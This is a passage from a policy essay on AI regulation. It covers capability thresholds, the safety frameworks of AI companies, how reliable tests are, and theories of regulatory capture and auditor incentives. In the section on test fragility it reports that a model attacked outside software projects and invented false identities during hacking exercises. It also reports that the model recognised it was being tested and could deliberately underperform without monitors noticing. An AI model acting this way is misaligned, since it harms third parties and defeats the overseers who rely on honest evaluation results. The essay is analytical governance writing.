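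The under secretary's power to raise a threshold but not lower it also affects who has a reason to lobby the office. A developer just above the threshold has a reason to press for an increase, while people who think it is too high would gain nothing by asking for a reduction.

The bill's ban on new state duties makes the choice of threshold matter more. If the under secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, the federal system would no longer cover a developer with a model of 5 × 10^26. A state's power to regulate that developer would then depend on how courts read the ban, and under a strict reading no state could. Trahan's November revision would remove most of this problem by softening the ban. Its full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is not yet clear whether she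 would also allow the thresholds to be lowered.

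## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold selects models by how they perform on a test, rather than by the amount of computation used to train them, as a compute threshold does. Test performance is closer to what the public cares about, but a capability threshold is much harder to write down. A complete one includes a named ability, a test for that ability, a pass mark, and a consequence for any model that reaches it.

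For example, a rule could require an auditor to approve a model's safeguards before its developer releases it if the model, running without its filters, completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in at least three of ten attempts. A developer, an auditor and a judge could all agree on which models that rule covers, even if they thought the threshold was wrong.

A more common idea is that a model is dangerous once it gives significant help to a weapons maker. This defines the ability only loosely, because the weapon could be a pipe bomb or a pandemic virus and the maker could be a teenager or a government. It also doesn't specify a test. If 18 per cent of novices completed a set of laboratory tasks with the model, against 8 per cent without it, one expert might point out that the model more than doubled the success rate, and another that four in five novices still failed. Both would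 be right, and the rule has no pass mark to settle the disagreement. Nor does it set a consequence, so the developer could accept that the help was significant and release the model anyway.

Failing to set a pass mark in advance probably does the most damage, because the developer then decides what counts as passing after seeing the results, often with a launch date approaching.

### Deciding which models to test

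Capability thresholds are also circular, since a model has to be tested to find out whether testing is required. The June executive order has this problem because it doesn't require developers to ask whether their models are covered, and some may prefer not to know.

The usual answer, from Heim and Koessler, is to apply a low-cost first filter and test only the models it selects. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, combines two such filters. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second filter is based on spending, not revenue, it would include a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition of a frontier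 model based on capabilities, with technical help from CAISI. That last change would bring back the circularity unless the regulator kept a low-cost filter as a first step.

Automated tests could serve as a second filter. If 40 new models a year exceeded the compute threshold, officials could run a standard set of questions and hacking exercises on all of them, taking a few days for each. Trials with human participants, or weeks of probing by virologists, might be feasible for only eight. The score that sends a model to the experts should be well below the score that triggers legal duties, because missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm. Officials would also need the power to review a small model based on other evidence, as the European Commission can.

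### The thresholds companies set themselves

Companies wrote most of the existing capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as "if-then" commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

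OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

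OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. These descriptions of ability are fairly precise, but the closest they come to a pass mark is the word "many". An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework does not describe the tests in detail.

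OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is an example of how the company fills those gaps. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did well on that version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical.

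OpenAI's decision to apply the label looks right, but it depended on the company being cautious, because its wording also allowed the opposite answer. The published examples come from browser software and an operating system, and a company keen to avoid the label could have argued that these were not "many" critical systems.

OpenAI also used its own judgement to decide what should follow from the designation. It announced the designation on 1 September 2026 and released Astra two days later, having concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up those refusals, so the real protection is better than 91.5 per cent, but OpenAI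 has not published the figure at which it would have held the model back. A threshold that allows release with good enough safeguards needs to specify how good they must be, as well as what level of danger triggers it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists.

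The CB-2 wording is the more careful of the two. According to its footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top universities, and the specialists in question might number in the hundreds. The baseline for comparison is what such a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look harmless compared with the one before it, even as the total help from models kept growing.

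The policy lacks a test for whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine this, so some cases can be hard to decide. In June 2026 the company treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the report that accompanied the release, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader might wonder how much more help CB-2 would require. For the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concluded that most of the case for staying below CB-2 rested on exercises in which people working with the model found its strategic judgement and expert-level ideas inadequate. These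 exercises may be the best evidence available, but another panel of experts might reach a different conclusion.

A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic also has a threshold for models that automate AI research, which a model can meet if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the company's example, if a normal year's improvements are equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to having 81 times as much. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it decided that steady overall progress would not count even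 if AI tools were doing much of the work.

The table shows which parts each threshold has.

| Threshold | Ability | Test | Pass mark | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Exploiting unknown flaws, or running new kinds of attack, unaided | Chosen by OpenAI | "Many" hardened systems, or one new attack from start to finish | Safeguards during development and before release |
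| Anthropic's CB-1 | Helping people with basic training to make and use a known type of weapon | Chosen by Anthropic | "Significantly" | Filters, access controls and security against theft |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replacing a leading specialist in designing a new weapon | Chosen by Anthropic | Work that only hundreds of people could otherwise do | At least the same protections, over more uses |
| June 2026 executive order | Cyber operations | Classified | Classified | Up to 30 days' government access, if the developer agrees |

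Companies can also change both their thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. On 26 May it revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and two weeks later it published its finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic did not need an outsider's agreement to make the change, though it publishes marked-up copies so that readers can compare the wording. The timing does not show that it changed the threshold to suit the model.

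The consequence of crossing a threshold has weakened more clearly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has firmly promised to delay only if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is a fair point about voluntary thresholds, and also a good reason to put them in law, where they would bind every developer at once. Anthropic itself says that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

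### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed verifiers, instead defines the harm. In the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It could help someone make or release a weapon in a way that public sources could not. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

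This definition determines what covered developers' safety frameworks must address, what licensed verifiers assess and when the commerce secretary can halt a model. Compute and company size determine which developers the bill covers. The definition is less exact than its numbers suggest, because they measure only the size of the disaster. An auditor also has to know how likely the disaster is, which the bill describes with the words "foreseeable" and "material" rather than with numbers.

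Estimating the likelihood that a model will help cause a catastrophe means multiplying several guesses. Suppose that 1,000 people would like to cause a mass killing in a given year, that one in 100 of them tries to use the model, that one in ten of those gets past the safeguards, and that one in 100 of those succeeds because of the model's help. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.01 a year, or one in a century. If each of the four guesses is too high by a factor of three, the true figure is about one in 8,100 years. If each is too low by a factor of three, it is about four in every five years. Two honest auditors could put the same model at opposite ends of that range, and neither could prove the other wrong in time to prevent a catastrophe. By contrast, two auditors who ran the same hacking test often enough would get similar scores.

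A threshold based on tested ability misses dangers that nobody thought to test for. It also treats a secured, unreleased model the same as one on sale to the public. The harm definition is therefore useful for stating what the law is meant to prevent and as a ground for emergency orders against unforeseen dangers, but it is a poor trigger for routine duties. The bill leaves developers largely responsible for turning harm into testable thresholds, as they must set their own catastrophic-risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. The under secretary has 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks, and could use them to require a test and a pass mark for each threshold.

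### What test scores can support

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack is about as close as anyone has come to a measurement that a law could rely on. The simulated network is the same for every model, and the institute can see exactly how far each attempt gets. When the institute tested an early version of Mythos in April 2026, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 per cent to 65 per cent. If a retest produced six successes, chance alone could explain the difference. The network also had no active defenders, so even a precise score would be weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank.

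Suppose Congress regulated any model that can complete this attack in at least half of tests, and that a model's true success rate is 30 per cent per attempt. If each test consists of one attempt, the model scores 30 per cent and its developer has no duties. If each test allows three independent attempts and counts any success, the same model fails a test only if all three attempts fail, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, of tests. It therefore scores about 66 per cent and is regulated.

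The right test setup depends on the attacker. A criminal gang targeting thousands of companies can tolerate failing most of the time, so the three-attempt test fits it better. A spy targeting one particular ministry may lose the chance at the first alarm. A statute therefore needs to specify both the pass mark and the number of attempts.

The software around a model can matter just as much. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which it uses for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The puzzles have nothing to do with weapons, but if a law had set a threshold of 80 per cent on this test, Astra would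 have fallen above or below it depending on the software. ARC Prize rightly treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, but an auditor trying to find out how dangerous a model could become when used by skilled people should test it with the best setup those people could assemble.

The models that most need testing are also the most likely to exceed what the tests can measure. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. A law could easily adopt that as a threshold. But in June 2026 METR gave three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. It had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Any statute with a threshold in hours would have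 needed a rule for choosing among the three figures.

Tests of what a model tends to do are even more fragile than tests of what it can do. The British institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that were too hard for it, with an internet connection that appeared to have been left open by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, sometimes inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). A law that restricted models with an attack rate above 5 per cent would have covered Astra under the first wording but not the second.

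Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had the same difficulty. It tested a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

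A model could undermine a capability threshold by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. A developer who wanted a low score could therefore perhaps get one by adding an instruction, and an outside tester might not notice from the model's answers. The results do not show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to.

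A high score can therefore place a model above a threshold with some confidence, but a low score is much weaker evidence that a model is below it. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, however it interpreted the exercise. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the testers used poor tools or that the model didn't try.

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests how a law could treat models near a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, more than three weeks before it decided that the model had reached the threshold. A statute could likewise apply safeguards once a model gets near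 the threshold and lift them only if the developer shows that the model is below it. For that evidence to be credible, auditors would need access to the version without filters and to the model's reasoning. They would also need the right to train the model further on the task, since a model that has been deliberately underperforming may improve suspiciously fast. The drawback is that some harmless models would spend weeks under unnecessary restrictions.

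### Who should set and revise the pass mark

Congress has the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, but it is badly placed to choose tests. If it had written ExploitBench into a law in the spring, the test would have been useless by September, when the leading model scored 100 per cent and may have seen the answers. Vague language also causes problems. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal relies on "severe risk" for its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability without defining the term. She cites as a precedent a 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

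An agency can revise a test faster and keep dangerous questions secret. Before making a binding change, it would still have to give public notice, take comments and explain its reasons. This takes months, but Khan argues that open consultation helps keep revisions from favouring what the industry wants. After *Slaughter*, a president could also press the agency's head to change the pass mark for a favoured company, but a court could at least examine the published reasons.

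Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the job to NIST. Her six principles, released on 7 October 2026 without bill text, call for heightened review of systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST is good at measurement but has little experience of giving companies orders, so it would be better suited to designing tests than to deciding the consequences. Private standards bodies have a wider pool of experts, many of them from the developers, but they work slowly and by consensus. In 2023 the European Commission asked two of them to produce technical standards under the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

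Developers can write a new test in a week, but only they lose money when a model crosses a threshold. The ARI blueprint addresses this conflict of interest by letting developers contribute evidence while the regulator sets the standards. Each developer's framework would have to define its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, explain why its tests are sufficient, and specify when the developer would notify the government. ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower the standard of safety from one cycle to the next, though better science could justify relaxing a particular technical rule. That protects against quiet weakening, but officials may hesitate to set a demanding standard if they can never lower it.

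Under a sensible division of work, Congress would name the abilities and the consequences, and the agency would choose the tests and pass marks, with the power to tighten or loosen them. Developers and outside researchers could propose new tests, and the agency would have to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The law should also freeze the pass mark for each model on the day testing begins. If the results reveal a danger that the test was not designed to catch, officials can use their emergency powers, but neither they nor the developer should be able to change the pass mark once they know the results.

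## What regulatory capture is and why auditors soften their scrutiny

Freezing the pass mark once testing begins would stop an examiner from changing it to suit a result. But the examiner would still decide how hard to test the model, which attackers to consider and whether to investigate an odd score. If those decisions repeatedly favor the developer, critics will say that the industry has captured the agency. People say this of almost every regulator that disappoints them, often with little evidence, so the term needs a strict definition.

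### A test for capture

The most careful definition comes from two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that a critic could prove the statement wrong;
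2. that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry set out to cause the move, and did enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations fail on the third point. Carpenter and Moss compare them to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the murder. That evidence makes the son a suspect, but it isn't enough to convict him.

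The best historical evidence offered for regulatory capture is a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

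They admit that such a high bar will miss some real cases, but think false alarms are the more common mistake. The bar seems right for anyone accusing a particular agency of capture, but it is too strict for someone designing a new agency. Companies rarely write down that they intend to corrupt their regulator, and a legislature can sensibly guard against a danger it could never prove afterwards.

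Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were abolished, or if both the rules and the agency were replaced. Critics often recommend these remedies after finding evidence of only weak capture.

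### Cases that resemble capture

Suppose a developer's engineers tell the audit body that its hacking test counts harmless network scans as attacks, and officials correct the test. The developer benefits, but so does everyone who relies on the results. Even *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021), a book about how banks co-opt their regulators, accepts that officials need the industry's input to write sensible rules, but it objects to disproportionate influence. Lobbying is useful when it gives officials a fact or an argument that they can check and that would be just as good coming from a rival or a campaigner.

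A shortage of staff can produce the same results as capture. If the NSA had too few review teams to meet its deadlines, developers could release some models unreviewed. That would be Congress's fault for not funding enough teams, not capture, unless developers had lobbied to keep the budget small to escape review. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers legislatures as well as agencies.

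Some officials agree with the industry without having been captured by it. A new head of the audit body might believe that most fears about AI are overblown, and have said so for years before any company took an interest in him. If voters elected a president who promised light regulation, appointing him is a democratic outcome, even if his decisions turn out badly.

Political control is also distinct from capture, unless the industry arranged it. The White House might tell the head of the agency to clear a model built by a friendly company, or to find fault with one built by a critic. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss an agency head who refused. Such pressure can hurt a company as easily as help it. An agency free of industry influence could still give whatever answer the president wanted.

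The definition is hardest to apply when an agency adopts a developer's own test because nobody has a better one. The public interest is in measuring the danger as well as anyone can, and for now the developer's test does that. Policy has not moved away from the public interest, so the agency is not captured, even if the developer's model scores well.

Suppose that a university publishes a clearly better test a year later, and the developer's model looks much more dangerous on it. Keeping the old test because switching is a nuisance would be inertia, but it would be capture if officials kept it because the developer, knowing the new test was better, had spent months persuading them to distrust it. An outsider would see the agency using a company's test in all three situations, and could tell them apart only by reading the agency's emails, meeting records and reasons for rejecting the alternative.

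### Regulation as something an industry buys

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four favours a company might want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

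Cash is the least attractive of these, because new firms will enter the industry to share it. Stigler's example was America's quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. He argued that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every newcomer. Control over entry avoids this problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

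A democracy may grant such requests even when they cost the public money. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and is worth $1 billion to five companies. No household will spend a weekend studying the rule to save $10, but each company could spend many millions defending its $200 million. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this idea to Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little. The companies can also supply the votes and money that political parties need.

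Stigler tested the theory on lorries. In the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and he found stricter weight limits where railways made mostly short journeys, because lorries could best compete with them there. States with many lorries on farms had looser limits. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a lorry that served two or more railway stations, and at 14,000 for one that served a single station and so took no business from the trains. In his second test, on when states began licensing 11 occupations, more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

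The theory implies that a large AI developer might welcome an expensive audit because a start-up could not afford one. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the same pattern in drug approval and in the 2010 American banking reforms, whose costs large firms could bear more easily than small ones. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, nonetheless thinks Stigler's claim was too absolute. A safety rule can do good overall and still protect incumbents as a side effect.

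Stigler's way of finding capture is also unreliable. He told researchers to infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained from it. But the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large mills stopped asking for changes once they had met the standard, and one economist concluded that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but the standard could also have survived because it was popular or because American laws are hard to change.

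Treating capture as the purchase of barriers has a more basic problem, which is that many of the industries now accused of capturing their regulators wanted fewer rules, weaker enforcement, or a federal agency that would override stricter states. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. At the end of the same book, they add that regulators devoted to one industry, like the airline board, have become much less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental rules. An AI audit body would be a single-industry regulator, so its designers have reason to worry about both barriers and corrosive capture.

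### An agency that hides what it finds

Stigler treated the state as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) separated the legislature from the agency. In its mathematical model, Congress wants to serve the public but has no time to study the firm it regulates. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. If Congress can't tell, a low-cost firm can claim high costs and keep the extra payment.

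Congress therefore relies on an agency to investigate. The agency sometimes obtains proof of the firm's true costs and otherwise learns nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found nothing. A low-cost firm has good reason to reward the agency for hiding it.

An AI auditor could be in much the same position, except that it would report on danger instead of cost. An examiner who has watched a model write a working exploit could leave that run out of his report and call the results inconclusive. His superiors would find it hard to detect the omission, because honest testers often get inconclusive results too.

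To keep the agency honest, Congress has to pay it more for producing proof than the firm would pay for silence. In simplified form, the condition is:

B ≥ G / (1 + λ)

Here B is the agency's reward for producing proof, and G is what the firm gains if the agency stays silent. The firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a favour worth one dollar, so λ (lambda) measures how much is wasted. Cash bribes are risky and rare, so Laffont and Tirole have in mind inducements such as future jobs, personal friendships and campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency. A firm can also cater to an agency's wish for a quiet life by not criticising it in public.

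If silence is worth $100 million to a developer, and a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the developer $5, Congress must offer at least $20 million for proof. If the same favour costs only $1.25, Congress must offer at least $80 million. No government pays its inspectors on that scale. The other two ways to satisfy the condition are to make favours more expensive to deliver or to reduce what the firm gains from silence. In the model, Congress reduces the firm's gain, but this weakens the firm's incentives to cut its costs.

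In the model, the agency's only power is to withhold information, so only groups that gain from secrecy can influence it. Consumers who want the information disclosed have no influence, however well they organise, because the agency has nothing to offer them.

Laffont and Tirole concede that a benevolent Congress is "clearly an oversimplification", as its members have donors too. If the legislators also want the finding buried, nobody is left to pay for the proof. The model also depends on evidence that an examiner either has or lacks. This fits a capability evaluation fairly well, since a recording of a successful attack is hard to dispute. It fits an adequacy assessment badly, because an examiner who privately doubts a developer's safeguards but writes that they are good enough has not hidden any document.

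### Capture by paperwork

An agency can also lose control when nothing is hidden. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wendy Wagner (2010) describes regulators who receive far more material than they can use. American law requires an agency writing a rule to consider every comment it gets and sets no limit on their length. Courts, by contrast, limit the number of pages in an appeal brief and sometimes the type size. A company with many lawyers and engineers therefore has an incentive to send more than the agency can use.

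When an industry floods an agency with thousands of pages of technical argument, the agency's outside critics are affected first. A small public-interest group lacks the resources to read it all, or to explain to its donors why the details matter, so it drops out. Officials then hear only from the industry, which also makes most of any threats to sue. Staff who joined the agency to fight pollution may end up relieved to let the industry draft a rule, because that is the quickest way to finish it.

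Examiners can quickly end up with more documents than they have time to read. If a developer submitted 20,000 pages with a new model, an examiner reading 40 pages an hour would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days unless it extended the review, so three people would have to spend almost all their working time reading to finish.

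Wagner assumes that officials must consider everything they receive and that no well-funded opponent will sort through it for them. Her evidence comes from environmental rule-making. An inspector is in a somewhat stronger position than a rule-writer because he can ask for a specific test log and set the rest aside.

She admits that it is hard to say how much information is too much, and that people can disagree about it. A company may file a long submission to overwhelm officials, or because the subject really is that complicated. Her theory also conflicts with Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, because she thinks information capture can happen even when the company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone and officials are determined to resist. By their definition, that would be a failure of administration rather than capture. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but the public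 gets the same poor rule in both cases.

### Seeing things as the industry does

James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that an industry can win over its regulators by shaping how they see the world. He says that before the 2008 crash, the financial industry gained the cooperation of federal agencies partly by persuading them that deregulation served the public. In ProMarket's summary of the three mechanisms he identified, regulators are more inclined to accept the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people in their social circle.

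An examiner with a doctorate in machine learning might hear conflicting views about a worrying test result. A celebrated researcher at the developer, who taught two of the examiner's friends, tells him that the result is an artefact of the test. A biosecurity campaigner he has never met tells him that it is real. The examiner cannot settle the matter himself before his report is due. He sincerely believes the researcher, and nobody has offered him anything to do so.

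Status and friendship can sway an inspector only where the evidence leaves room for judgement. An inspector who reads a pressure gauge has little need to consider anyone's prestige. Where tests are new and experts disagree, he has to decide whom to trust, and these are the easiest criteria to use.

Cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his original paper was distinguishing it from ideology. An official who thinks like a banker may have picked up those views from bankers or from reading the same economics textbooks. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully conceded the problem. He wrote that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes, and that researchers can hardly collect data on whose children go to school with lobbyists' children.

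Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, officials who come to share the outlook of the companies they regulate are captured only if the companies deliberately cultivated that outlook for private gain and the public suffered as a result. An examiner who picked up a developer's attitudes over two years of shared lunches, without anyone planning it, would not count as captured.

### How honest examiners go soft

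Wagner and Kwak both describe officials who come to favour the industry without deciding to. An examiner's ordinary working conditions can also lead him to favour developers, even if he isn't fond of them and reads every page.

The most familiar reason auditors soften their scrutiny is concern for their careers. J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense whom Laffont and Tirole quote, observed that an officer who is too strict with contractors may damage his chances of a second career with them. Companies don't have to offer anyone a job for this incentive to work, because officers can see where their predecessors went. But career prospects could also make auditors stricter, because a developer might pay well for an examiner with a record of finding what others missed. We have to look to studies of actual regulators to see which effect is stronger.

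Examiners also depend on the people they examine. *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a report by CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry, notes that financial firms know more than their regulators, so the two sides must deal with each other constantly. The same is true of AI developers. Engineers who used to talk freely to an examiner may say very little after one harsh report, and he will then learn less about the next model. He may therefore overlook a small problem in the hope that they will tell him about a large one. This sometimes benefits the public, but he can use the same reasoning to excuse every problem he overlooks.

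Most of the general counsels, chief risk officers and others interviewed for the CFA Institute thought that the press exaggerated regulatory capture and that regular contact with regulators was vital to good regulation. They had an interest in saying so, but they are surely right that regular contact is vital.

Auditors have an incentive to write clean reports because adverse ones take longer to write and defend. Suppose an examiner has 220 working days a year to review 12 models. A clean report takes him 15 days, and an adverse one takes 45 because the company contests every line. Twelve clean reports would take 180 days, so he has time to make only one of the twelve adverse. If three models deserve adverse reports, he must work through his holidays, fall behind, or decide that two of the cases are less serious than he first thought.

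Blame may matter more than any of these. Suppose that an examiner thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that he can only pass it or block it. If he blocks a harmless model, the developer complains to his superiors and his career suffers a little. Call that a cost of 1. If he passes a dangerous model and investigators trace the harm to his decision, the cost to him is 30. They will manage this only half the time, since the attacker may have used several models or covered his tracks. The examiner's expected costs are:

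Passing the model: 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.3

Blocking the model: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

So he passes the model. Suppose that a missed danger does society 1,000 units of harm and a needless block does 1. The expected harm to society is then 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, if he passes the model and 0.98 if he blocks it. His choice is much worse for the public, and he would have made the same one if a missed danger did a million units of harm, because his calculation leaves out harm to society.

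In general, the auditor blocks a model when the chance of danger exceeds c / (c + tB), where c is how much a needless block hurts him, B is how much it hurts him when investigators trace a missed danger to him, and t is the chance that they do. The table shows how this cut-off changes. The last row applies the same rule to society, which a missed danger harms whether or not anyone traces it to the auditor.

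| Situation | Needless block (c) | Missed danger (B) | Chance of tracing (t) | Blocks if danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examiner | 1 | 30 | 50% | 6.3% |
| Investigators trace every miss | 1 | 30 | 100% | 3.2% |
| They trace every miss, and blame is heavier | 1 | 100 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Blame is heavier still, and few people mind a block | 0.1 | 200 | 100% | 0.05% |
| Society | 1 | 1,000 | Not relevant | 0.1% |

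Better investigation would change the decision on the original model only if the blame were also heavier, because a 2 per cent risk is still below the cut-off of 3.2 per cent. In practice, the examiner also has to estimate the risk himself, usually by multiplying several guesses. If he would prefer to pass the model, he can lower each guess slightly and sincerely arrive at 0.5 per cent, without feeling that he has made a choice.

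### The opposite error

The examiner in the fourth row is too cautious. If a model has a 0.08 per cent chance of being dangerous, he expects to lose 0.16 by passing it and 0.1 by blocking it, so he blocks it. Society's expected loss is 0.8 if the model is released and almost 1 if it is blocked, so release would be better for society. An examiner is too cautious whenever the ratio of the blame he expects for a miss to the blame he expects for a needless block is greater than the ratio of society's losses from the same two errors.

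Critics of the Food and Drug Administration have long argued that its reviewers face more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. When an approved drug injures people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom learn that it would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug.

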